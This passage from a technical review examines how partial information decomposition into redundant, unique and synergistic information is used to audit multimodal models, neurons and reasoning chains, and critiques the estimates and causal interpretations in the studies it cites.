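In their main experiment, Fang and colleagues take video and audio as the sources and condition on the text. The model therefore has the question in every run, which avoids the problem of images without questions. They decompose I(V,A;Y|T), the information that the video V and the audio A together give about the model's answer Y once the text T is known.

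VITA-1.5 7B and two sizes of Qwen2.5-Omni were tested on MUSIC-AVQA, a set of questions about videos of musical performances. The test used 1,800 questions that depend mainly on sound, 1,800 that depend mainly on sight and 1,800 that require both, such as whether the violin is playing the higher pitch. The next table gives the results for the questions that require both, with the components in bits.

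| Model | Unique to video | Unique to audio | Redundant | Synergy | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy without audio (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VITA-1.5 7B | 1.35 | 0.60 | 0.004 | 0.22 | 57.8 | 56.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 1.25 | 0.55 | 0.003 | 0.21 | 52.0 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 1.42 | 0.65 | 0.004 | 0.32 | 62.0 | 58.0 |

Fang and colleagues conclude that the models rely more on video than on audio and rarely combine the two, even when the question requires it. They call this a "sensory synergy bottleneck".

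There is good evidence that the models rely on video. Removing the audio lowered accuracy by only 1.6 to 4 points on these questions, and swapping videos between cases lowered it more than swapping audio did. Video-unique information also appears in earlier layers than audio-unique information or synergy. But the models can use sound when a question depends on it. On the questions about sound, VITA-1.5's accuracy fell from 51.6% to 25.4% without the audio.

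The evidence for low synergy is weaker because it depends on redundancy being almost 0. Estimated redundancy was at most 0.005 bits in all three groups, including the questions about which instruments are visible. That is surprising for musical performances, where people can often answer the same question by either seeing or hearing a violin. BATCH underestimates both redundancy and synergy when its training stops too early.

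For Qwen2.5-Omni 7B, MMI would turn the same three mutual informations into 0.65 bits of redundancy, 0.97 of synergy, 0.77 unique to video and none unique to audio. Synergy would be the largest component in all three models. Fang and colleagues' estimates are almost at the opposite end of the segment, where synergy is as low as any non-negative measure allows. This ambiguity arises because the video and the audio are each informative once the model has the question. It hardly arises in the image-and-text studies, where the image alone gives almost no information.

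The totals are also too high. The prompts offer at most four options, so a total cannot exceed 2 bits, but the totals are 2.17 bits for VITA-1.5 and 2.39 bits for the larger Qwen model.

Fang and colleagues also kept the video and audio the same and changed only the question. Replacing a question about whether the violin is playing the high pitch with one about which instrument is playing greatly reduced synergy in the late layers. The unique components changed little in the early and middle layers. This suggests that how a model combines its inputs depends on the task. But the new question has different possible answers, so the target changed along with the question. The paper presents the comparison only as an illustrative example.

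### Strengthening visual information

In *GEOPID*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to change how much a model uses its images. They find the directions in which the hidden vectors of image and text tokens vary, and count an image direction as vision-unique if it is perpendicular to the main text directions. During inference, they multiply only the part of each image vector along these vision-unique directions by 1 + α, where α is a chosen strength.

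Kim and colleagues measure the information about the correct answer along each set of directions separately and do not require the components to add up to the total, so the result is not a partial information decomposition (PID) in the usual sense. For questions that require looking at the image, their synergy is 3.56 times the total information and their vision-unique component is 1.34 times that total, whereas no component of a non-negative PID can exceed the total.

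The measurements still vary with the type of question. Kim and colleagues used Claude Opus 5 to sort questions by whether the text is sufficient, the text suggests an answer, the image is necessary, or both are necessary. The vision-unique component was strongest for questions that require looking at the image. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it was stronger for correct answers to such questions than for wrong ones, but when the text was sufficient, it was stronger for wrong answers. This led Kim and colleagues to test whether strengthening the component would improve answers.

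Kim and colleagues applied the method to 22 models on 14 benchmarks, using 100 labelled questions for each combination to choose the layer and strength. Accuracy on the remaining questions rose by an average of 7.63% relative to its original level. Three versions of one model, ViGoRL, account for most of this gain. When they set the layer and strength by a fixed rule instead, the ViGoRL models gained 22 to 45 points on average, and the other 19 gained 0.8 points.

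One ViGoRL model gained 91.2 points on one benchmark, so its original accuracy was below 9%. A score that low may mean the model was failing to give usable answers, which the method could have fixed without improving the model's use of images. Across all models, accuracy rose most on questions that need both inputs, by 9.6 points, which fits Kim and colleagues' account. But accuracy also rose by 3.5 points on questions that the text alone can answer, where stronger visual information should not have helped.

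## What has the decomposition shown in other neural networks?

The vision-language studies mostly checked their components against the models' accuracy. Human judgement is a different check, because people can often tell whether they recognised a joke from the words, the speaker's face or both together.

### Human ratings

Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal Fusion Interactions*, took 50 cases from each of five datasets. Two datasets, VQA 2.0 and CLEVR, contain questions about images, and the other three contain video clips labelled for sentiment, humour or sarcasm. Three annotators saw both inputs and the correct label, then used verbal definitions rather than a redundancy measure to rate redundancy, each input's unique information and synergy on a scale from 0 to 5.

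The annotators agreed moderately. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance, was 0.43 to 0.54 for the four components. Within single datasets it was much lower. For synergy, it was −0.07 on sentiment, −0.03 on humour, and −0.04 on both sarcasm and questions about images. So the annotators seem to have agreed that questions about images need more synergy than video clips do, but not on which clips need more than others. The same group's paper on the CVX and BATCH estimators had reported an alpha of about 0.7. That paper's main text mentions 50 cases per dataset and its appendix mentions 10, which may explain the difference.

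On the questions about images, one annotator consistently rated the image's unique information highest, while the other two chose synergy. This is the same ambiguity as in the earlier question about a car's colour. (The published average ratings for these questions show no unique information at all, which doesn't fit this account.)

Liang and colleagues also used a less direct method, asking people to guess the label from one input alone and from both, then computing BROJA with the single-input guesses as the sources. The largest component matched the direct ratings on the two image datasets and on sarcasm. On humour, two components tied in one version of the method, and on sentiment, the largest component depended on the version. The comparison supports the ratings, but it doesn't test CVX or BATCH on the inputs. In the earlier test of those estimators, the largest component matched human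 ratings in four of six datasets.

### Choosing a model from the estimates

The paper on CVX and BATCH also used the estimates to choose models. The decomposition took the two inputs as the sources and the correct label as the target. The researchers trained ten kinds of model on ten synthetic datasets with different mixtures of the components. For a new dataset, they found the synthetic dataset with the most similar proportions and recommended the three models that had done best on it. On six real datasets, the recommended models reached 95% to 100% of the best model's accuracy.

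This is easier to achieve than it sounds. On the humour dataset, three of the models scored 65%, 61% and 60%, so even the lowest of these scores was 92% of the highest. A comparison with three models picked at random would show how much the decomposition contributed.

There is better evidence that different models suit different data. A model that averages separate predictions from the two inputs scored 74% on redundant data, 55% on data with unique information and 66% on synergistic data. A model that multiplies the features of the two inputs scored 75%, 73% and 74%. Knowing that a dataset is mostly redundant would therefore justify using the averaging model, which is simpler.

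By 2026, researchers were building the components into models. In *Information-Theoretic Decomposition for Multimodal Interaction Learning*, Yang, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out that an average over a dataset hides differences between cases. Their network splits each case's representation into a redundant part, two unique parts and a synergistic part. It makes a prediction from each part and learns to weight the predictions for each case. Yang and colleagues report higher accuracy than existing methods on several datasets. But training losses, rather than a redundancy measure, define the parts, so the higher accuracy isn't evidence that the "synergistic" part contains synergy in the PID sense.

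### How many neurons hold a label?

Ehrlich, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations*, took the neurons in a layer as the sources and the correct label as the target. They asked how many neurons someone would have to read together, on average, to get a piece of information about the label. Every component has a smallest group of neurons that provides it. Their measure, representational complexity, averages the sizes of these groups, weighted by the number of bits in each component:

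C = Σ (bits in a component × size of its smallest group) / total bits

If single neurons provide all the information, C should be 1. If only all n neurons together provide any, it should be n.

Ehrlich and colleagues trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and computed C with the shared-exclusions measure. The layers they analysed in full had only five neurons, which already give 7,579 components. They also restricted each neuron to four or eight values. Without this limit, almost every image would produce different activations, and every layer would appear to determine the label.

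Across 20 training runs, complexity fell during training and was lower in later layers. The same was true of a larger network trained on photographs. For wider layers, Ehrlich and colleagues grouped the neurons in pairs and proved that the resulting value is at least half the true complexity and never more than it.

They also compared complexity with two other quantities. The number of dimensions needed to describe the activations locally fell during training but had no consistent order across layers. A measure by Reing and colleagues, the average reduction in uncertainty about the label from each extra neuron, fell only early in training and also showed no order across layers.

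Ehrlich and colleagues treat the ordering as evidence for their measure, because they expect representations to get simpler from layer to layer. This is a weak argument, since the ordering is also the result they report. But their measure's disagreement with Reing and colleagues' measure isn't necessarily a contradiction. If one of five neurons records the label and the rest are irrelevant, someone picking neurons at random without repeats needs three tries on average to find it. Reing and colleagues' measure therefore gives 3, even though one neuron is enough to identify the label.

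A different redundancy measure could also change C. For two neurons, C is 1 plus synergy's share of the total information, which gives these values for neurons that are each equally likely to be 0 or 1:

| What the two neurons record | BROJA | MMI | Shared exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One records the label, the other is random | 1 | 1 | 1.42 |
| Each records one digit of a two-digit binary label | 1 | 1.5 | 1.21 |
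| The label is their exclusive-or | 2 | 2 | 1.42 |

Shared exclusions can give the same complexity to a label that one neuron records and a label that neither neuron reveals alone. With eight values per neuron, the complexities differ, at about 1.55 for the first case and 1.9 for the second. The measure also gives a lower complexity when both neurons record the label than when only one does, so some of the fall in complexity during training could come from more neurons repeating the same information.

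### Neurons trained on the components

In *A General Framework for Interpretable Neural Learning* (2023, published in PNAS in 2025), Makkeh, Graetz and colleagues used the components to train a network instead of describing one. Networks usually learn by backpropagation, which adjusts every connection to reduce a single error for the whole network. In their network, each neuron has its own objective, a weighted sum of PID components. The target is the neuron's output, which is either high or low, and the two sources are the data the neuron receives and context that guides its learning.

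The weights in the sum depend on the task. If the context is the correct label, the neuron maximises redundancy, so that its output reflects what the data and label share. Without labels, the context can be the output of other neurons. The neuron then maximises the information unique to its data, so that it doesn't repeat what the others encode. Makkeh and colleagues chose shared exclusions because with this measure the neuron can calculate how a small change in its connections would change each component. Their networks learned supervised, unsupervised and memory tasks.

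Two sources were not enough for good classification, because neurons that all maximise redundancy with the same label tend to learn the same thing. In *What should a neuron aim for?*, Schneider, Neuhaus and colleagues (2024) added the other neurons in the layer as a third source. A neuron's goal can then be based on just one of the 18 components, the information that the data and the label each provide but the other neurons do not. They report accuracy comparable to backpropagation on handwritten digits, with one hidden layer.

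The accuracy was measured without giving the network the labels, so it is an independent check that the goals work. It doesn't show that shared exclusions measures redundancy correctly. For a neuron that copies an input bit unrelated to a two-valued label, shared exclusions gives 0.415 bits of redundancy between the input and the label, while BROJA gives none. The neuron can still score higher by encoding information that the label also carries, which may be all that training requires.

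Halder, Zhang and Dutta (2026) write in *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* that redundant information has also been used as a training goal in knowledge distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from a larger "teacher".

### Repetition in written reasoning

Halder and colleagues themselves studied the long chains of reasoning that language models write before answering. They wanted to find steps that only repeat earlier ones. Their sources are the current step and all the steps before it, and their target is the final answer. A single chain is only one case, so they had another language model rewrite each problem and its solution up to 50 times with different numbers. They then turned the texts into embeddings, sorted these into ten clusters and computed BROJA with CVX. Their index for a step is

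redundancy − η × (the larger of the step's unique information and synergy)

where η is at least 1. A positive index marks the step as repetitive.

On a benchmark with labels for redundant steps, the index classified 61.9% of steps correctly, compared with 51.6% for similarity between embeddings and 48.4% for a score based on ordinary information gain.

Halder and colleagues also counted the repetitive steps in each chain. On grade-school problems, this count had a rank correlation of 0.73 to 0.95 with the chain's length, depending on the model. Some correlation is inevitable, because longer chains have more steps that could be repetitive. They also averaged over groups of chains with similar lengths, which tends to strengthen the correlation.

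In a further test, a small model was fine-tuned on chains with more or fewer repetitive steps. Training on less repetitive chains made its answers shorter, with little change in accuracy. Repetitive chains tend to be longer, though, so choosing the shorter chain for each problem might have worked as well.

One of the paper's examples shows a problem with interpreting the components. The question is how many hours a week James runs if he runs x miles a day, five days a week, at 10 miles an hour. The answer is x/2. The first step of the reasoning repeats the value of x, which already determines the answer, so later steps can add no information about it. Under any non-negative measure, the fourth step should therefore have no unique information and no synergy, but its largest estimated component is unique information, at 0.71 bits.

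The likely reason is that ten clusters are too coarse to recover x/2 from x. The fourth step states the answer directly, so its cluster is more informative. The index may still be useful for finding repetition, but its components measure how easily the answer can be recovered from the clusters, not what the text implies. Using 20 clusters instead of 10 raised the same step's synergy from 0.12 to 0.34 bits and left its largest component unchanged. That check used 1,000 versions of the problem, while the benchmark test used only 50 of each problem.

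### When should encoders agree?

Many multimodal systems train their encoders to produce similar vectors for inputs that belong together, such as a clip's images and words. In *To Align or Not to Align* (AAAI 2026), Fang, Zhang and Chan tested when this alignment helps. They trained two encoders to predict the same label, each from its own input, and added a penalty of adjustable strength for dissimilar vectors. They then measured each encoder's accuracy on its own.

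In synthetic data, they controlled how many of the features that determined the label appeared in both inputs. With 0 or 2 shared features, stronger alignment lowered accuracy. With 4, moderate alignment was best. With 6 or 8, stronger alignment raised accuracy until the gain levelled off. The alignment penalty made the vectors more similar in every case, even when accuracy fell. This is strong evidence that the effect of alignment depends on redundancy, and it doesn't rely on a redundancy measure because the redundancy was built into the data.

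For real data, Fang and colleagues used BROJA estimates to decompose the information that the inputs carry about the correct label. On digits presented as images and sound, the images carried 0.97 bits of unique information, and alignment slightly lowered the image encoder's accuracy. On sentiment clips, the text carried both redundant and unique information, and its encoder did best with moderate alignment.

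The sarcasm clips fit this pattern less well. Synergy was the largest component for video and sound, at 0.20 bits, yet alignment raised the video encoder's accuracy from 54% to 62% and the sound encoder's from 58% to 66%. Fang and colleagues attribute these gains to the 0.14 bits of redundancy.

### Would another measure change the results?

The paper on CVX and BATCH compared I_min with BROJA on synthetic data. Both measures found the same largest component in all four datasets built to contain a single component. However, in the redundant dataset, the first input alone gave 0.25 bits in the I_min results and 0.16 bits in the BROJA results. The choice of redundancy measure can't change that quantity, so the two sets of estimates must also have differed in some other way.

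Fang et al. and Halder et al. used only BROJA, but the components they published are enough to calculate what other non-negative measures could give. The table shows the full range, from Hi-Fi to MMI, assuming that their mutual information values are correct. The last row uses η = 1.25, as Halder et al. did for this problem.

| Quantity | BROJA | Possible range |
|---|---|---|
| Unique to images, digits | 0.97 | 0.94 to 1.01 |
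| Unique to text, sentiment (with video) | 0.163 | 0.162 to 0.168 |
| Redundancy, sarcasm (video and sound) | 0.14 | 0 to 0.15 |
| Repetition index, fifth step about James | 0.15 | −0.19 to 0.41 |

The results for digits and sentiment hardly depend on the measure, but the classification of the fifth step does. Hi-Fi would make the index negative, so the step would no longer count as repetitive. On the sarcasm clips, Hi-Fi would give no redundancy, 0.06 bits of synergy and about 0.15 bits unique to each input. By Fang and colleagues' rule, alignment should then have lowered both encoders' accuracy, but it raised both.

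## Does a component measure what caused the output?

When an audit reports synergy between two inputs, the word could mean any of three things. It could mean synergistic information in the data, the sense used so far. It could mean that the model's computation is not additive, so the effect of one input depends on the value of the other. Or it could mean that someone would have to set both inputs to control the output, which is a causal claim. A PID measures only the information in the data, which can differ from both the computation and the causal effect even in very simple models.

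### An additive model can show synergy

Suppose a model counts how many of two inputs, a film and a note, are positive, so its output is 0, 1 or 2. Each input is positive for half the patients, independently of the other. The function is a sum, so its interaction index is 0.

The output is 1 for half the patients and 0 or 2 for a quarter each, so H(Y) = 1.5 bits. Given only the film, the output has two equally likely values, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, so I1 = 0.5, and likewise I2 = 0.5. Both inputs together determine the output, so I12 = 1.5. The co-information is 0.5 + 0.5 − 1.5 = −0.5, so every non-negative measure gives at least 0.5 bits of synergy, and BROJA gives 1 bit.

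A positive film always adds one point to the score, whatever the note shows. But the film gives 0.5 bits of information about the score to someone who hasn't seen the note and 1 bit to someone who has, and the difference counts as synergy.

Changing a weight can remove the synergy while leaving the model additive. If a positive note counted for two points, the total would reveal both findings, as in the two-bit copy, and BROJA would give no synergy.

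Whether a model is additive can depend on the scale. Van Santen and colleagues point out that the alarm that sounds only when both findings are positive is the limit of a model that adds the findings on the log-odds scale. As they make the alarm's response to the sum steeper, synergy under MMI rises from 0.04 to 0.50 bits, although the log-odds stay additive.

### Correlated inputs can show redundancy

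The next table uses the same counting model and varies only how often the film and the note agree. Each is still positive for half the patients. The figures are in bits.

| Film and note agree | Each alone | Both | Co-information | BROJA redundancy | BROJA synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 1.50 | −0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 1.56 | −0.06 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 1.37 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.47 |
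| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

The model applies the same rule in every row, so the shift from mostly synergy to pure redundancy comes entirely from differences in the patients. The model still needs both inputs in the last row, although an auditor might take the redundancy there to mean that it could do without one. If the film were missing and the model treated it as negative, the count would be one too low for every patient with a positive film, even though the note contains the same finding.

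### Why the data cannot reveal the mechanism

As an earlier example showed, if the film and the note agree for every patient, four different models have the same components because they give the same outputs. One copies the film and ignores the note, one copies the note and ignores the film, one outputs 1 only if both are positive, and one outputs 1 if either is.

Liardi and colleagues conclude from such cases that if a redundancy measure depends only on the probabilities and not on what the outcomes are called, it can't always distinguish different mechanisms, and intuitions about causes can't show which measure is right.

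Physicists and ecologists have the same problem when they look for interactions among three or more things at once. Pérez-Reche (2026), in *Higher-Order Interactions in Complex Systems*, reviews this work and distinguishes a system's mechanism from its behaviour, which includes the statistical dependence among its variables. *Disentangling high-order mechanisms and high-order behaviours in complex systems* (2022) illustrates the difference with three spins, tiny magnets that point up or down. The spins in each pair tend to point in opposite directions, but at most two of the three pairs can do so at once. The mechanism involves only pairs, but the total dependence is larger than the sum of the pairwise dependences. If the spins are never all alike and the other six arrangements are equally likely, any two spins have at least 0.17 bits of synergy about the third.

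Variables can also depend on one another without interacting. Pérez-Reche describes a model in which a shared, fluctuating environment produces redundancy, and in some conditions synergy, among such variables. A patient's illness is a shared environment in this sense, since it affects both the film and the note.

Synergy is still some evidence of a joint mechanism. *Synergistic signatures of group mechanisms in higher-order systems* (2024) found that group interactions produced synergy in both systems it examined, although the amount depended in a complex, non-linear way on the strength of the interactions.

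According to Van Santen and colleagues, a claim about mechanism requires more than the probabilities. It also requires a causal order, a scale on which "no interaction" has a meaning, and no hidden common causes or selection. Keeping only the questions a model answered correctly is a form of selection. An auditor of a trained model knows that the inputs come before the output. If the auditor also controls everything the model receives, no hidden variable can affect the output, so a pair of inputs has the same effect whether it occurred naturally or the auditor supplied it. But the data contain only some of the possible pairs, and with real images and questions, almost every pair is missing.

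### Separating interactions from dependencies

König, Günther and von Luxburg (2024), in *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution*, separate correlated inputs from interacting ones by measuring explained variance instead of bits. Let v(1) be the variance in the target that the best predictor can explain from input 1 alone, and v(both) the variance it can explain from both inputs. Their method has three steps:

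1. It fits the best predictor f that uses both inputs.
2. It fits the best additive predictor, g1(x1) + g2(x2).
3. It takes the difference, h = f − g1 − g2, as the pure interaction.

The explained variance then splits as

v(both) = v(1) + v(2) + Var(h) − D

where D is the part due to dependence between the inputs:

D = Var(E[g1|X2]) + Var(E[g2|X1]) + 2 Cov(g1, g2)

The first two terms of D measure how well each input predicts the other's additive effect. The covariance is positive if the two effects tend to push the target in the same direction, and negative if they tend to oppose each other.

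König and colleagues illustrate this with exam results. X1 is whether a student did the homework. X2 is whether the student studied for at least ten hours, except in the second row below, where it is whether the student attended a review session. Each feature is true of half the students.

| Points | Features agree | v(1) | v(2) | Interaction | Dependence (−D) | v(both) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
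| 4X1 + 4X2 | 75% | 9 | 9 | 0 | −6 | 12 |
| 4X1 + 2X2 | 25% | 2.25 | 0 | 0 | +0.75 | 3 |
| 8 × (X1 or X2) − 1 | 75% | 9 | 9 | 3 | −6 | 15 |

In the second row, the features explain more together than separately, even though they don't interact. The review session adds two points, but students who attend have usually skipped the homework, which lowers their scores by four. Attendees and non-attendees therefore both average three points, and the session's benefit appears only once we know who did the homework.

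Real data can have the same pattern. In a dataset of 6,496 wines, König and colleagues found that residual sugar alone was of little use for predicting quality, but it was valuable when combined with density. Sugar makes wine denser, but sugar and density have opposite effects on quality, so these cancel out unless both are known.

Unlike the co-information, this split can detect effects that cancel each other. König and colleagues construct two datasets in which each input explains half the variance and the two together explain all of it. In one, the inputs are independent and don't interact. In the other, the inputs are correlated, and an interaction raises the variance they explain together by exactly as much as the correlation lowers it. For the counting model with independent inputs, the split gives 0.25 for each input and nothing for interaction or dependence, so it doesn't show the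 synergy that appeared when measured in bits.

However, variance and bits measure different things. In the review-session example, attendance explains none of the variance but provides one bit of information about the exact score, because attendees score 2 or 6 and the others score 0 or 4. BROJA therefore gives 0.19 bits of redundancy and no synergy, while the variance shows a joint gain.

König and colleagues aim to explain the data, not how a particular model works. When the film and the note always agree, an additive predictor fits all four earlier models perfectly, so the interaction term is 0 for each. Telling these models apart requires testing them on films and notes that disagree.

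### Decomposing the effects of interventions

Jansma (2025), in *Decomposing Interventional Causality into Synergistic, Redundant, and Unique Components*, applies the structure of a PID to the effects of setting inputs. With two inputs, the calculation is as follows:

1. Set the film to each of its possible values, while the note varies as it normally does, and record the average output each time. The largest difference between these averages is E1, the film's effect.
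2. Do the same for the note to get E2, and for both inputs together to get E12.
3. Take the smaller single effect as the redundant part: R = min(E1, E2).
4. Calculate the rest by subtraction: U1 = E1 − R, U2 = E2 − R and S = E12 − E1 − E2 + R.

No part of the decomposition can be negative. Take an "or" gate whose two inputs are independent and each positive with probability p. Setting one input to positive guarantees an output of 1, and setting it to negative leaves an average output of p, so E1 = E2 = 1 − p. Setting both inputs controls the output completely, so E12 = 1. This gives a redundancy of R = 1 − p and a synergy of S = p. If positive inputs are rare (p = 0.1), the effect is 90% redundant, because making either input positive will usually change the output. If they are common (p = 0.9), the effect is 90% synergistic, because turning the output off usually requires setting both inputs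 to negative. An interventional decomposition therefore still depends on how common positive inputs are in the population.

The next table shows the method's results for the four models that the data could not distinguish and for the counting model. Each finding is positive for half the patients.

| Model | E1 | E2 | E12 | R | U1 | U2 | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the film | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
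| Copies the note | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Both needed | ½ | ½ | 1 | ½ | 0 | 0 | ½ |
| Either suffices | ½ | ½ | 1 | ½ | 0 | 0 | ½ |
| Number of positives | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The method correctly identifies the input that a model ignores, which no decomposition of the original data could do. But it gives the same result for "both needed" and "either suffices", whereas the sign of the interaction index distinguishes them. It also assigns redundancy and synergy to the counting model, even though that model is additive. This happens because the minimum in step 3 treats two effects of equal size as the same effect, as MMI does with information. Jansma acknowledges this criticism of MMI and notes that other definitions of redundancy could replace the minimum.

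Yang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality*, also calculate in bits but set the inputs independently, with every value equally likely. They count the information each input then gives alone as unique and the remainder as synergy. This removes any redundancy that comes from correlations between inputs among the patients, so the counting model gets the same result in every population, though that result still includes 0.5 bits of synergy. They also state that redundancy is always zero once the inputs are independent. This follows from their choice of measure rather than from the intervention, since BROJA gives 0.31 bits of redundancy for the alarm, whose inputs are independent.

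Jansma also tested a language model, a version of DistilBERT that rates how positive a text is. Jansma added one or two words to 25 openings such as "this movie is" and measured the effect as the change in the model's raw score. Because these effects can be negative, Jansma adapted the minimum to keep their sign. "Horribly bad" had a strongly negative redundant effect, since either word lowers the score. "Really bad" had a strongly negative effect unique to "bad". "Not bad" had a strongly positive synergistic effect along with a negative redundant one, because the model treats each word as negative on its own.

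These results match how people would read the phrases, but Jansma chose the three phrases to illustrate the three components, so the results are more a demonstration than a test. Removing a word does have one advantage over blanking out an image, because the shortened sentence is still an ordinary input.

### Can observation be enough?

Jansma was responding partly to *Decomposing causality into its synergistic, unique, and redundant components* (Martínez-Sánchez, Arranz and Lozano-Durán, 2024). The paper's method, SURD, defines causality as the information that past observations give about a future event, and splits it into redundant, unique and synergistic parts. SURD also measures the uncertainty about the event that the observed variables leave unexplained, called the "causality leak". The paper compares SURD with four other methods on 17 systems, including predators and prey, turbulent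 flows and coupled equations, and reports that only SURD gave results consistent with the known structure of every system.

Jansma objects that a quantity computed from the joint distribution alone "cannot yield true causal insight", because the effects of interventions depend on more than that distribution. Another objection is that SURD leaves out redundancy between groups of variables, such as information available either from one variable or from two others together. Since SURD's components must still add up to the total, it must assign this information to the wrong component.

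One of SURD's own test cases supports the first objection. Two identical variables, Q2 and Q3, drive a third, and SURD reports mostly redundant causality from the pair. If the equations used only Q2, the observations would be the same, and so would SURD's result. The order of events can't show which variable is responsible, because Q2 and Q3 both come before the effect. The leak can't either, because it measures only how much of the effect is unexplained.

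The best reply is that interventions are often unavailable and can mislead. Martínez-Sánchez and colleagues note that nobody can intervene in the stock market of 2008, and that experiments on brains or the climate may be unethical. *Observational causality by states and interaction type for scientific discovery* (Martínez-Sánchez and Lozano-Durán, 2025) repeats the concern that an intervention may force a system out of its natural states, so that the result no longer describes its normal behaviour.

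Most of this reply doesn't apply to a trained model, because an auditor can run it thousands of times with altered inputs at little expense and without harming anyone. The concern about unnatural states does apply, since blank or mismatched inputs can produce them. That is a reason to choose interventions carefully, but it doesn't make the original data more informative about an input the model ignores.

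### Which intervention answers which question?

Swapping an input for one from a random case tests whether the model's output depends on that input. Conditional resampling, described earlier, resamples one input given the other. This tests whether the output depends on anything in the resampled input that the other doesn't already indicate.

Suppose a model copies the film, and the note agrees with the film for 90% of patients. The table shows how often each intervention changes the output.

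| Intervention | On the film | On the note |
|---|---|---|
| Swap | 50% | 0% |
| Resample given the other input | 18% | 0% |

Both interventions show that the model ignores the note, although the note carries 0.53 bits of information about the model's output. Resampling makes the film look less important because the new film usually shows the same thing as the old one. If the film and the note always agreed, resampling would never change the output, and an auditor could wrongly conclude that the model ignores the film as well.

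König and colleagues use conditional replacement because they want to learn about the data, and they consider independent replacement unsuitable for that. An auditor who wants to know what a model uses needs independent replacement, even though it creates mismatched pairs.

The result also depends on whether the auditor counts changes case by case or compares averages. If a model reports whether the film and the note show the same side, setting every film to "left" still leaves half the pairs matching, so Jansma's E1 is 0. Yet swapping each film for a random one changes the output for half the patients. An average effect of zero therefore doesn't show that a model ignores an input. To find out whether the inputs interact, the auditor has to change each one separately and both together, and compare the results.

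**Blocking an internal pathway** tests whether an input's effect passes through a particular part of the network. In a vision-language model, for example, information from the image might reach the answer through the question's positions or directly from the image's positions. If blocking one route doesn't change the output, the other may have carried the same information. If the output does change, this may be because later layers received signals unlike any in training, rather than because they lost information about the image.

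Combining the block with a swap gives a clearer test. The auditor swaps images with the route open, repeats the same swaps with it blocked, and compares how often the answer changes. If the swaps change the answer only when the route is open, the image's effect depends on that route. Jansma suggests that the decomposition would apply naturally to interventions on a language model's internal computations, with internal features instead of whole inputs as the causes.

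## Can a single decision be decomposed?

The components of a partial information decomposition (PID) are averages over many cases. A patient who wants to know why a model flagged them is asking about one case, and the average may not describe any case. In the earlier example, either the film or the note is blank for every patient and the other input supplies the whole diagnosis, yet BROJA gives half a bit of redundancy and half a bit of synergy. Finn and Lizier (2018), in *Pointwise Partial Information Decomposition using the Specificity and Ambiguity Lattices*, use this example to argue that a measure must compare inputs case by case to determine whether they give the same information. They credit *Towards a Synergy-based Approach to Measuring Information Modification* (2013) with first suggesting the three PID equations for a single observation.

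### The alarm, one patient at a time

Pointwise mutual information, i(x;y) = log2[p(y|x) / p(y)], applies to a single case. *On the symmetry of evidential support* (2026) describes it as how much less surprising the outcome y becomes once someone learns the reading x.

The next table applies it to the alarm that sounds only when the film and the note are both positive. Each is positive for half the patients, independently of the other, so the four rows are equally common. The figures are in bits.

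| Film | Note | Alarm | Film alone | Note alone | Both | Co-information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | Negative | Silent | 0.415 | 0.415 | 0.415 | 0.415 |
| Negative | Positive | Silent | 0.415 | −0.585 | 0.415 | −0.585 |
| Positive | Negative | Silent | −0.585 | 0.415 | 0.415 | −0.585 |
| Positive | Positive | Sounds | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Average | | | 0.311 | 0.311 | 0.811 | −0.189 |

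The alarm is silent for three quarters of patients. A negative film guarantees silence, so it gives log2(1/0.75) = 0.415 bits of information about that outcome. A negative note gives the same 0.415 bits, so it adds no information once the film is known to be negative.

If only the note is positive, the alarm stays silent, but the note lowers the probability of silence from 75% to 50%. The note made the actual outcome less likely, so it gives log2(0.5/0.75) = −0.585 bits. If both findings are positive, one raises the probability of an alarm from 25% to 50% and the other raises it to 100%.

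No patient has a co-information near the average of −0.189. The zero in the last row could also mean either no redundancy and no synergy, or equal amounts of both. Telling these apart requires a redundancy measure, as it did for the averages. *Bits and Pieces* (2020) explains that the whole decomposition can be done for single cases in this way.

The three pointwise measures described earlier agree only when both findings are negative, where they give 0.415 bits of redundancy and nothing else. They disagree about the other patients:

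| Patient | Measure | R | Unique to film | Unique to note | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the note is positive | I_ccs | 0 | 0.415 | −0.585 | 0.585 |
| | I_± | 0.415 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| | Shared exclusions | −0.170 | 0.585 | −0.415 | 0.415 |
| Both are positive | I_ccs | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| | I_± | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| | Shared exclusions | 0.415 | 0.585 | 0.585 | 0.415 |

A patient who asked why the alarm sounded could be told either that each input contributed separately or that the inputs overlapped and interacted. The information values for this patient are 1, 1 and 2 bits, as in every case of the two-bit copy, so the dispute over that example applies here too.

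### Misinformation or a defect of the measure?

Finn and Lizier explain negative values with a gambler who divides money between bets according to the best available probabilities. At fair odds, a bet on silence returns 4/3 of the stake and a bet on the alarm returns four times the stake. After seeing a positive note, the gambler puts half the money on each. If the alarm sounds, the money doubles. If it stays silent, the gambler gets back only two thirds of the money, which gives the negative value log2(2/3) = −0.585. Over many bets the note is worth having, even though it sometimes causes a loss. Finn and Lizier call information that usually helps but misleads in a particular case "misinformation".

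Some negative components are unavoidable in single cases. The note's redundant and unique information must add up to −0.585 bits, so at least one of them is negative under any measure that satisfies the equations.

Negative components are harder to defend when no reading is misleading. For example, the shared-exclusions measure gives negative redundancy for the exclusive-or. *Introducing a differentiable measure of pointwise shared information* (2020) argues that someone who knew only that at least one of the two readings had occurred would be misinformed. This is correct, but anyone who sees the film or the note knows more than that.

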